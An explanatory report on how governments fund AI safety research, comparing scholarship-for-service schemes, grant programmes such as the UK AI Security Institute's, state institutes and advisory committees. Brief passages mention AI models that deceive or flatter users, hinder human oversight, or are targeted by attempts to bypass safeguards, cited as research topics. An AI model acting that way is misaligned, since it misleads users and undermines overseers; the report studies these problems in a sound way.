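# Government support for AI safety research through scholarships, institutes and committees, and whether committees shelve proposals

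## What governments can set up, and what it means to shelve a proposal

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Part of it is testing systems for dangerous abilities, such as giving a user real help towards building a biological weapon. Another part, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Research that makes AI more capable, or applies it to physics or medicine, is not safety research, even when the same people do both.

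A government that wants more AI safety research can pay people to do it through scholarships and grants, set up its own research institute, or appoint a committee to advise it. Critics of committees say ministers appoint them to make awkward proposals disappear from view, which the British call "kicking into the long grass". Political scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether this happens, though most of it concerns subjects other than AI.

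### Why a state would pay

The Government of Canada's public description of its AI safety body, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, gives the institute's purpose as putting governments in a position to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. It mentions fraud and impersonation using synthetic content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Much of that harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought the system, and they would benefit from its prevention without paying for it. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it.

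Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that private producers invest too little in benchmarks, the standard tests used to measure and compare AI models. Let *I* be the money spent on keeping a benchmark valid, *B* the resulting validity, *V(B)* the value of that validity to society and *C(I)* the cost. A planner acting for everyone would choose *I* to maximise *V(B) − C(I)*. A private producer captures only a share α of the value, between 0 and 1, so it maximises *αV(B) − C(I)*. The producer stops investing sooner than the planner would because it receives only part of the value that each extra dollar creates.

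Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose validity equals spending, and spending *I* million dollars is worth 20√*I* million to society. The planner then spends $100 million, while a producer who captures half the value spends $25 million.

That model has a single producer. Competition adds a second reason to underinvest, because a firm that delays an AI model for an extra month of testing loses sales to rivals that skip it. Every firm might prefer that they all test, yet none would want to go first. Governments face a similar temptation to underinvest. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China while the risks affect every country, so any one country's safety research benefits foreigners who did not fund it.

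Developers do have reasons to study safety, since they lose business if a model ignores instructions. The case for public money is therefore strongest for rare, large harms, whose victims are mostly not customers. A shortfall in private research also does not settle what the state should do about it. A law that made developers pay for testing would address the same shortfall with little public spending, and such a law is often the proposal that a research programme or committee competes with.

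### Money for AI and money for AI safety

Governments can spend heavily on AI research that has little to do with safety. On 22 July 2026 the US government announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional committee that the goal was "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world", as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The money comes from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The programme's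 challenges concern healthcare, energy, infrastructure and national security, according to GovCon Wire, a trade news site. Projects in these areas need not examine whether any AI system is dangerous.

Headline totals also mix different kinds of money. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Energy Department was putting over $250 million of its own budget into research awards, while members of a public-private consortium were contributing over $800 million to the mission. Some of the consortium's contributions may be in kind, since Google offered $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

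The new national safety institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and staffs of a few dozen people, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 allocates $50 million of its $2.3 billion in spending, about 2 percent, to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as Swensrude (2026) reported in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*.

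### The three instruments

| | Scholarships and grants | State research institute | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A funding body picks the subject; expert reviewers usually pick the winners | Ministers create and fund it; its staff run the research | A minister or legislature picks the members and the question, and later decides what to do with the answer |
| What it costs | Any sum; $1 million is enough for a small programme | About $10 million on average | From a few hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million |
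| How soon it starts | Months for grants; years before a new student is trained | About a year | Days to announce; six months to three years or more to report |
| What it produces | Papers, testing tools, trained people | Test results, methods, expertise inside government | A report with recommendations |
| Whom it can compel | Only recipients, under the terms of the award | Almost nobody | Nobody has to follow its advice; some inquiries can compel witnesses |

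A scholarship pays for a person's training. In a scholarship-for-service scheme, the student then either works for government for a set time or repays the money. A project grant pays researchers for a defined piece of work over a fixed period. Grants can move fairly fast when there is political will. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and by the following July officials had picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The US government has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, select which research proposals receive federal money. Kovac reports that thousands of scientists have criticised it.

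A state research institute is a standing, government-funded body that employs its own researchers. Canada took a year to set one up. The responsible minister first signalled interest in November 2023, and the April 2024 budget allocated $50 million, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. The institute launched in November 2024, when CIFAR, the research organisation that runs part of its programme, published *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). At launch, officials had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to examine models before their release. The institute sits inside the innovation ministry, and one of its two research streams consists of projects that outside scientists propose and CIFAR manages, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A country therefore need not choose between an institute and grants, because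 an institute can also award grants.

Committees are the quickest to announce. The Labour government elected in July 2024 commissioned a review of the health service within days, Paxton and Rutter note in *Reviewing reviews* (2025), a study of British policy reviews. They advise allowing at least six months for most reviews. In the United States, congressional commissions cost from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million, and their deadlines range from under six months to three years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Their recommendations are advisory, and Congress usually has no duty to reply.

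A legislature can give a committee's proposals more weight by agreeing in advance to consider them. In five rounds of military base closures, Congress had a commission draw up the list of bases and bound itself to consider that list under a fast-track procedure, which kept individual members from bargaining over their own district's base. Each commission's influence came from the statute that created it, and few committees have such a statute.

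### Which countries have an institute or a fund

The most recent broad comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation in Beijing, and the project's leaders came from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge. The report assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Each indicator is based on a set of yes-or-no facts. Three are relevant here: whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent specialist body, whether it has a national safety research institution, laboratory or programme, and whether its government has created dedicated funding for AI safety research.

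Nearly half of the 24 countries have what the assessors call relatively stable arrangements for safety research and risk assessment, meaning one of the top two of five grades. The second-highest grade requires a national research body, a published national report on AI safety or risk, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. A country can therefore earn it without a safety research fund, and one that has only a fund would miss even the third grade. "Nearly half" is a fair estimate of how many countries have organised safety research in some form, but the grades don't show how many have set money aside for it. The assessors also recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so secretive governments may score too low.

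The mapping by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which leaves out the United States and China. Eleven had a body for evaluating AI as of 30 July 2026: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom (the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI) and the European Union. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Israel, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa had none. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

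Membership of the international network of such institutes is a poor substitute for this list, because the network includes Kenya (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). Names also change. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute has since become the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

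Dedicated research money is harder to trace, though there are clear, small examples in Canada. The Government of Canada (2025) announced $1 million for alignment research with AISI, and CIFAR announced two more safety commitments of about $1 million each in early 2026.

### Kinds of committee

"Committee" here means any group that a government or legislature appoints to advise it. The differences between these groups matter because researchers have mostly studied one kind at a time.

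A public inquiry investigates a past event, usually a disaster or a scandal, in public. British ministers can set one up under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets the chair require witnesses to give evidence. They can also set one up outside the Act, but then the chair doesn't have that power. An independent review studies a policy question and makes recommendations. Someone from outside government leads it, alone or with a panel, and it has no legal basis of its own. Paxton and Rutter describe the royal commission as the most formal kind of independent review, with a royal warrant and typically 10 to 16 members. Britain has not had one since a commission on the House of Lords finished in 2000.

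A legislative study commission answers to lawmakers. The Congressional Research Service counts over 170 congressional commissions since 1989, all of them temporary, though some only organised commemorations. A standing advisory body has no end date and moves from question to question, so it may never produce a final report that anyone could adopt or ignore.

Three differences limit how far findings about disaster inquiries and congressional commissions apply to reviews of AI policy. A disaster inquiry usually begins when press coverage is near its peak, so coverage would fall afterwards with or without the inquiry, whereas a review of AI policy may begin when there is hardly any coverage. Inquiries also often recommend that an agency change a procedure, which is easier than passing the new law that an AI review might call for. Finally, a congressional commission reports to people who can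 legislate, while a British reviewer usually reports to a minister who must first persuade colleagues.

### Four things "shelving" can mean

To shelve a proposal is to let it lapse without openly rejecting it. People who accuse committees of this tend to treat four claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. Suppose a bill would require pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a large AI model before the developer releases it. In March the government appoints a committee.

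In one version of the story, newspapers carry sixty articles on the bill in February and five in June, although the date of the vote has not moved. The long grass claim, in the strict sense, is that sending an issue to a committee reduces its media salience, the amount of press coverage it gets over a given time. Coverage of most issues fades anyway, so a fair test compares issues that went to a committee with similar ones that did not.

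In another case, the decision comes late. Legislators planned to vote on a bill in May, but they waited for the committee's report and passed the bill unchanged the following April. During those eleven months, developers released models without the tests the bill requires. To show that the committee caused the delay, a researcher needs some idea of when legislators would have voted without it.

The government may also ignore the recommendations. For example, the committee might back the bill and suggest ten improvements, and ministers might thank its members but take no further action. Researchers can count how many recommendations a government accepts and how many it carries out. The two figures can differ widely because accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort. A simple count also gives a change of wording the same weight as the bill.

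The last possibility is that the committee displaces a rival proposal. Suppose ministers ask it to look only at research funding. It reports on time, the government adopts every recommendation, and universities get the money. The testing bill then dies at the end of the session because legislators feel that they have dealt with AI safety. The committee would look like a complete success if judged only by how many of its recommendations were adopted. Displacement is the hardest of the four to detect, because the bill might have failed anyway.

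A grant programme or an institute, like a committee, can take the place of a law. Among 136 provisions on testing AI, Schwab and colleagues found 23 that create institutes, test facilities or similar infrastructure without requiring anyone to test anything. They describe the usual order as "capacity first, obligation deferred". A count of provisions cannot show whether the obligation would have come sooner without the institute.

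## The case for scholarships and research grants

Paying researchers takes less new administration than setting up an institute. Research funders already know how to advertise a scheme, find reviewers and send money to universities, so ministers can start a scheme without a new law or organisation. They can also use another country's scheme. For example, Canada's $1 million for alignment research supports Canadian projects through a fund that AISI launched in July 2025, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*.

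Supporters also say that the field is short of trained people, but the evidence is mixed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to its fund from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so plenty of people want to do the work. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. Applicants want far more money than the fund has, but the figures are at least consistent with a shortage of people who can lead a good project, since the rest may have been too inexperienced or had ideas that were weak or off topic. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is more definite about a shortage in the neighbouring field of AI security. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, describes a serious shortage in government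 of experts trained in both AI and cybersecurity.

A better argument is that grants support researchers outside AI companies. The companies employ safety researchers mostly to work on their own models. AISI's grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A company has little reason to pay for work like that, since its rivals could use the published results just as easily. University researchers also train students, and they can criticise a developer without risking their jobs.

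### How a scholarship-for-service works

The best-documented model is CyberCorps, which has trained cybersecurity specialists for the US government since 2001. It began with 31 students. By October 2025 it had produced 5,341 graduates, and its budget for that fiscal year was about $72 million, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026).

NSF awards a university up to $2.5 million over three years, and the university picks the students on merit. Students must be US citizens or permanent residents and study full time. Each gets tuition and fees for up to three years, a stipend of $27,000 a year for undergraduates or $37,000 for graduate students, and $6,000 a year for travel, books and training. In return, students spend their summers in government internships. After graduating, they work in AI or cybersecurity for a public body for at least as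 long as the scholarship lasted.

Students have to find these jobs themselves, according to NSF's *FAQ*, but the programme runs job fairs and agencies may hire its graduates without the usual open competition. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, must approve each post. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the programme to place at least 70 percent of scholars in federal executive agencies. Up to 20 percent may work for Congress, state and local governments and similar bodies, and up to 10 percent may teach cybersecurity at a participating university. Graduates have 18 months to start work and five years to complete their service.

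A graduate who doesn't complete the required government service has to repay the scholarship. Suppose a student receives $120,000 over a two-year master's degree. If she leaves her government job after eleven months of the required two years, she owes the full amount, but if she leaves after exactly one year, she owes half. Whatever she fails to repay becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. NSF can waive the debt if service is impossible or repayment would cause extreme hardship, but it released only twelve students from all or part of their obligations between 2014 and 2023, according to its *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024).

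For most of its history, the programme placed nearly all its scholars in jobs. Among scholars who first found work between 2015 and October 2025, 55 percent did so within three months of graduating and another 26 percent within six. The National Security Agency has hired 846. The cost has been moderate. MeriTalk, a trade news site, put total scholarships at $621 million for about 4,700 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each.

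Whether graduates stay is less clear. Congress's auditor, GAO, found in 2022 that only 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered the surveys on how long they kept their jobs, too few for reliable results. It is also hard to tell how many would have joined the government anyway. Some students who spoke to reporters had always wanted to work in public service, while others had never considered it and signed up to pay for their degrees. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that very little public research exists on the programme, despite its age. NSF's own evaluation found that 72 percent of supervisors rated its graduates above comparable employees, but universities choose these students for their ability, so the rating doesn't measure how much the scholarship itself contributed.

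### When the government stops hiring

The repayment clause depends on government having jobs to offer. In 2025 the Trump administration froze much federal hiring and cut the workforce. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) describes emails, starting in February, that told CyberCorps students their jobs at NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and a defence contracting agency were cancelled. More than 200 students organised to seek a way out of their debts. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that, according to one student, a promised October job fair never took place, and that an official email had advised students to "get creative" in their search. The administration also proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65 percent.

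The cuts left some graduates without qualifying posts, but no official count shows how many. The latest placement rate, 95.3 percent as of October 2025, probably leaves out graduates who are still within their 18 months, the group the freeze hit. Two years earlier, the rate was 94 percent of a smaller total. If both rates covered every graduate since 2001, the programme would have needed about as many new placements in those two years as it had new graduates (829), which seems inconsistent with the cancelled offers.

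OPM responded in November 2025 by promising a mass deferment of the deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue 'mass deferment' of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). It said at the time that it had not yet moved any scholar into repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then offered students 100 internships and graduate posts. By April 2026, during another funding lapse, it had cancelled its summer internships for them, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF stopped new enrolment in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January 2026.

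A government copying this model for AI safety would face the same risk, with fewer employers to hire its graduates. CyberCorps graduates have worked for more than 300 public bodies, national laboratories and universities. A typical national AI safety institute has a few dozen staff, so a scheme that trained fifty people a year would soon run out of posts unless university and non-profit work also counted as service. The penalty may also do less to keep graduates in qualifying jobs in AI than in cybersecurity, because a company that badly wants a graduate can pay off the debt. Students have proposed two changes that would make the terms fairer. The government could guarantee a post with each scholarship, or cancel the debt of anyone who applied widely and found nothing.

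The United States has extended the programme to AI. In 2022 Congress asked for a study of an AI scholarship-for-service programme, which NSF delivered in August 2024. NSF renamed CyberCorps to CyberAICorps in 2026, and students can now specialise in protecting AI systems by taking at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities. Protecting AI systems from attack overlaps with AI safety research, but a student could complete the programme without studying alignment.

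### AISI's grant schemes

Britain has put its money into project grants instead, through three AISI schemes. The technology secretary announced the first, the Systemic Safety Grants, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with up to £8.5 million in funding. The aim was to make society more resilient to AI, for example by stopping fake images from spreading on social media instead of changing the models that produce them, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. After a general election, the new Labour government kept the scheme and opened its first phase. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that this phase offered £4 million to about 20 UK-based projects, at up to £200,000 each, with the money due in February 2025, nine months after the scheme was announced. AISI selected 20 projects.

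The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and was designed to move faster. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Grants*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the procedure. A researcher first sends a short expression of interest and hears back within two to four weeks. Those who pass spend about two weeks improving the full application with an AISI researcher, and a decision follows within four more weeks. The whole process should take eight to ten weeks. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones, so it can stop funding a project that isn't making progress. Small non-profits may find it hard to cover salaries until the money arrives, and AISI pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

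The Alignment Project is the largest of the schemes and the only one devoted to alignment. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million a project, sometimes more, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Applications were open for six weeks. The fund has since grown to £27 million. The first 60 projects probably received less than £450,000 each on average, since that figure assumes AISI spent the whole fund on them, and it planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

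Much of this money comes from sources other than the British government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, along with several philanthropic funders and the governments of Canada and Australia. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which matter because few universities can afford to run experiments on large models. Company money allows a programme with a small public contribution to support more research, but it also raises doubts about grantees' independence when they study the donors' products.

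One of the first 60 projects comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. The grants are just starting, so AISI's announcement describes the grantees' plans and gives no findings. For now, the schemes can be judged only on how quickly they moved and how many people applied.

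### Grants in Canada and the United States

Canada funds this work on a smaller scale. CIFAR's second $1 million commitment of early 2026, enough for a handful of projects, was for research on how AI systems affect the people and institutions that use them.

In the United States, NSF ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 it announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million. The programme paid university researchers to find ways to show that machine-learning systems will behave safely. CyberAICorps has a second track for innovation in teaching, which offers up to $500,000 a project for courses and training materials, not safety research.

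### Whether grants and fellowships change what researchers do

Grant winners publish more than rejected applicants, but reviewers chose them because they looked likely to publish more. The best studies avoid this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups are much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the money.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied grant applications from 1980 to 2000 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they found that a standard grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attribute this to established scientists usually finding another grant when they lose one. In a companion paper on NIH fellowships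 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate, they again found about one extra publication over five years, but this was an increase of 20 percent for researchers at that stage. A fellowship also costs far less than a standard grant.

Money also affects whether people stay in research. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied Dutch grants for early-career researchers. Applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it. Part of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. Some of the winners' advantage therefore came at the expense of other scientists competing for the same later grants, so a government should not count all of it as a gain.

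A programme meant to build a new field also has to persuade people to change subject. Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), measured how NIH scientists responded to grants restricted to particular topics. It took a large amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

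All of this evidence comes from outside AI, mostly from medicine, where laboratories are expensive and careers follow a settled path. It applies best to the question of whom to fund. Early-career researchers have fewer other sources of money and have invested less in another subject, so a pound spent on them should change more. The 7 percent figure may be too low for alignment, since a theorist who is turned down for an alignment grant has fewer other funders to try than a cell biologist does. But that theorist would probably return to another subject, and publication counts would not show the loss to alignment.

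### What £10 million buys

Published figures suggest that a four-year doctoral place costs less than employing one person at an institute for a year. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, set a minimum doctoral stipend of £20,780 for 2025–26 and a standard fee of £5,006. If each student also gets £5,000 a year for equipment, travel and computing, a four-year place costs about £123,000. The average institute has a budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff, which works out to £200,000 to £250,000 per person per year, including computing and administration.

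| | Cost of one | What £10 million buys | When results come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral places | About £123,000 over four years | About 80 students | First papers in two or three years; trained researchers in about five |
| Project grants on Challenge Fund terms | £50,000 to £200,000 | 50 to 200 projects | Work starts in about three months; findings a year or two later |
| The largest standard Alignment Project grants | £1 million | 10 projects | Work starts in four or five months; findings over several years |
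| Institute staff | £200,000 to £250,000 a year | 40 to 50 people for one year, or 10 to 12 for four | Within months, once the institute exists |

Doctoral places provide the most time, about 320 student-years compared with 40 to 50 years of staff time. But students spend much of that time learning, and some will leave for other subjects or for companies' capabilities teams. Project grants are the quickest way to start work from nothing, but they pay people who already have the skills, so 50 new grants might only draw the same few experts away from other safety work. A funder could therefore combine the two, spending £5 million on 25 grants of £200,000 now and £5 million on 40 doctoral places, so that more people can apply for grants in five years' time.

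The table also doesn't show that AISI's schemes depend on its own researchers, who help applicants improve their proposals and then follow the projects. A country without an institute would have to get that expertise elsewhere, as Canada did by joining the British fund, or give its grantees less help.

### Whether officials can choose good safety research

Most schemes don't require civil servants to tell good safety research from bad, which critics say they cannot do. AISI sends full proposals to expert reviewers and then to a moderation board, and NSF usually has at least three outside experts review each proposal. The critics' objection would be stronger in the United States if the proposed rule letting political appointees select projects took effect.

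Experts are imperfect judges as well. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. Projects with a review score one standard deviation worse received 15 percent fewer citations and led to 14 percent fewer patents, after allowing for the applicants' earlier records. But in 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall looked only at the best-scoring of these grants and found that the scores barely predicted which would be most productive. Reviewers seem better at weeding out poor proposals than at ranking good ones.

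Judging AI safety research is harder than this, because a popular paper may still describe a method that fails on a dangerous system. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test built from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, gives some idea of how far experts agree. It estimates that humans match expert judgements of which proposal is better 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to justify expert review, but funders should still expect many mistakes. This error rate is a reason to spread money over many modest grants and renew the ones that go well, as the British government said it would do with the most promising Systemic Safety proposals.

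### Whether the money speeds up capabilities instead

Funding for safety research can also end up making AI more powerful. In one of AISI's own examples, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome is easier to predict, which could help researchers steer AI models away from unsafe behaviour. The project will also test whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance, which any developer would welcome, whether or not it cared about safety.

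Some overlap between safety and capabilities research is unavoidable, since a model that reliably does what its user intends is also a better product. Defenders of grants reply that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds hardly changes the pace, but the same sum matters a great deal in a small field like alignment. I see no error in that arithmetic, but it justifies only occasional spillovers into capabilities.

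 A programme that mostly funded capabilities work under another name would simply be wasting its money.

That can happen when the terms are loose. Myers found that changing subject is hard for scientists, so the easiest response to a new safety fund is to describe existing work as safety research. CyberAICorps's definition allows this because it covers both protecting AI systems and using AI to defend computer networks, and a university could concentrate on the second. The Alignment Project has tighter terms, covering research on how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The Challenge Fund is meant for research that would not happen without its money. Reviewers could apply that condition strictly by asking whether a developer would pay for the project anyway. If so, public money adds little, even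 if the project is described as safety research.

### Whether doctorates take too long

A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031. By then, AI may have changed drastically, and AI systems may be doing much of the research.

AI agents already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If agents can outdo experienced people at this kind of task, paying to train people in it for four years looks like a poor investment.

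But researchers had already identified the faults and could measure them, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Much of alignment has no such score, and someone must first decide which problem matters and what would count as solving it. AI does much worse at that kind of judgement. The best model in the *TASTE* study agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so 60 percent is not far above guessing.

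The two results weaken the case for training many people to carry out well-defined experiments, and strengthen the case for paying people who can choose problems and check the answers. A doctorate is a slow way to acquire that judgement, and nobody knows whether AI will still lack it in 2031. There are shorter routes, such as the master's degrees taken by about 55 percent of recent CyberCorps graduates; only 3.5 percent took doctorates. Fellowships for people who already have a doctorate in mathematics or economics would bring them into the field within months, and the NIH evidence suggests that money at that stage makes a difference. A government starting now would have good reason to spend most of its £10 million on such fellowships, project grants and computing time for automated experiments, and to keep a smaller number of doctoral places in case AI progress is slower than expected.

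## The case for a government research institute

Grant-funded research takes months to start, and training a new researcher takes years. When a company is about to release a more capable AI model, ministers need to know within days whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Supporters of a state research institute argue that only researchers who already work for the government, with their tests written and their access to the model agreed, can answer in time. The same researchers can compare each model with the last and advise ministers who would otherwise rely on what the companies tell them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

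Universities and non-profits test AI models too. The case for an institute therefore depends on what they can't do with project grants.

### Where project funding falls short

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that a project grant can pay for a good test but cannot sustain independent testing. To be independent, they say, testers must be able to choose their methods and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. They must also be able to repeat a test and keep testing as new models appear. A grant can cover this for a year or two, but nobody tests the next version once the money runs out.

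The evidence comes from twelve projects, carried out between 2022 and 2025, that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users. For each project, the researchers recorded who decided what to test and who controlled the computing, data, money and access to models. Six of the projects show the range:

| Project | Who designed the tests | What the project ran on | Independence of the African team |
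|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | African team | Computing paid for by a foundation grant | High, limited by cost |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | African team | University hardware and some rented computing | High, limited by reliance on volunteers |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | African team | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African team | Five short-term sources | Partial |
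| Uhura | African team | Free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| Kenya's part in a 2025 joint test of AI agents | Shared with other countries | Systems run by the lead institutes | Minimal |

Teams that designed their own tests but ran them on someone else's infrastructure were at most partly independent. The Uhura team used credits from OpenAI to test models that included OpenAI's own, which gives a tester some reason not to offend the company. All twelve projects relied on resources with an end date. None of the five benchmarking projects documents access to a company's model before its release, so their results came too late to affect the decision to release it.

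Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of fetal ultrasound, which researchers in Barcelona designed and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites could not supply the mix of expertise, institutional capacity and authority that the study needed. More computers alone would not have solved that problem, but a permanent team could build all three.

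The twelve cases support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Sunbird did its work on a grant and still scored high, so project money can support independence while it lasts. The authors also acknowledge that their definitions partly assume the link between infrastructure and independence. The cases do show a lack of continuity, but a university laboratory with a renewable ten-year grant could provide continuity just as well as a state institute. The argument for a state body is stronger when the test concerns weapons, because the testers may need secret information that a government would not give to a university. Few of the African projects dealt with anything of that kind.

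### How Britain built AISI

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

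The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. Some of the money goes on grants. Its American counterpart, US CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, The New York Times reported. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities in which the government is investing over £1.5 billion. Computing matters because a test that gives a model little time to work on a problem can make it look weaker than it is. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

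Supporters want an institute to have long-term funding, among other things, and AISI has some. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put AISI's share of its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 at £240 million, or £60 million a year, in its annual report (DSIT, 2026). The government then promised another £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

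The itemised list in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) does not give the period this money covers, so the annual increase is unclear. If AISI spends it over the three full financial years left in the settlement, its budget will rise by £40 million a year, to about £100 million. Over six years, the increase would be £20 million a year.

### Hiring and keeping experts

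Civil service recruitment is slow, while AI companies can take a candidate from application to first day in about a week. In 2024, AISI went to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces fair and open competition for government jobs. The Commission can legally exempt a post from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it, but a department normally has to argue for such exemptions. For AISI, the Commission tried "Class Approvals", which cover a small number of hires at once if each fits an agreed type of role and passes technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors these hires, publishes the senior ones, and has since offered the arrangement to other public bodies, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

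Pay at the AI Security Institute is high for government but low for the AI industry. The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In June 2026 the institute's advert for a joint leader, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000. The director's post pays less, at £100,000 to £162,500, according to the institute's *Director AISI*.

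These terms have helped AISI to recruit, but the supporters' case is weaker on whether it keeps people. Staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a 24-month temporary appointment. In May 2026 the institute had an interim director.

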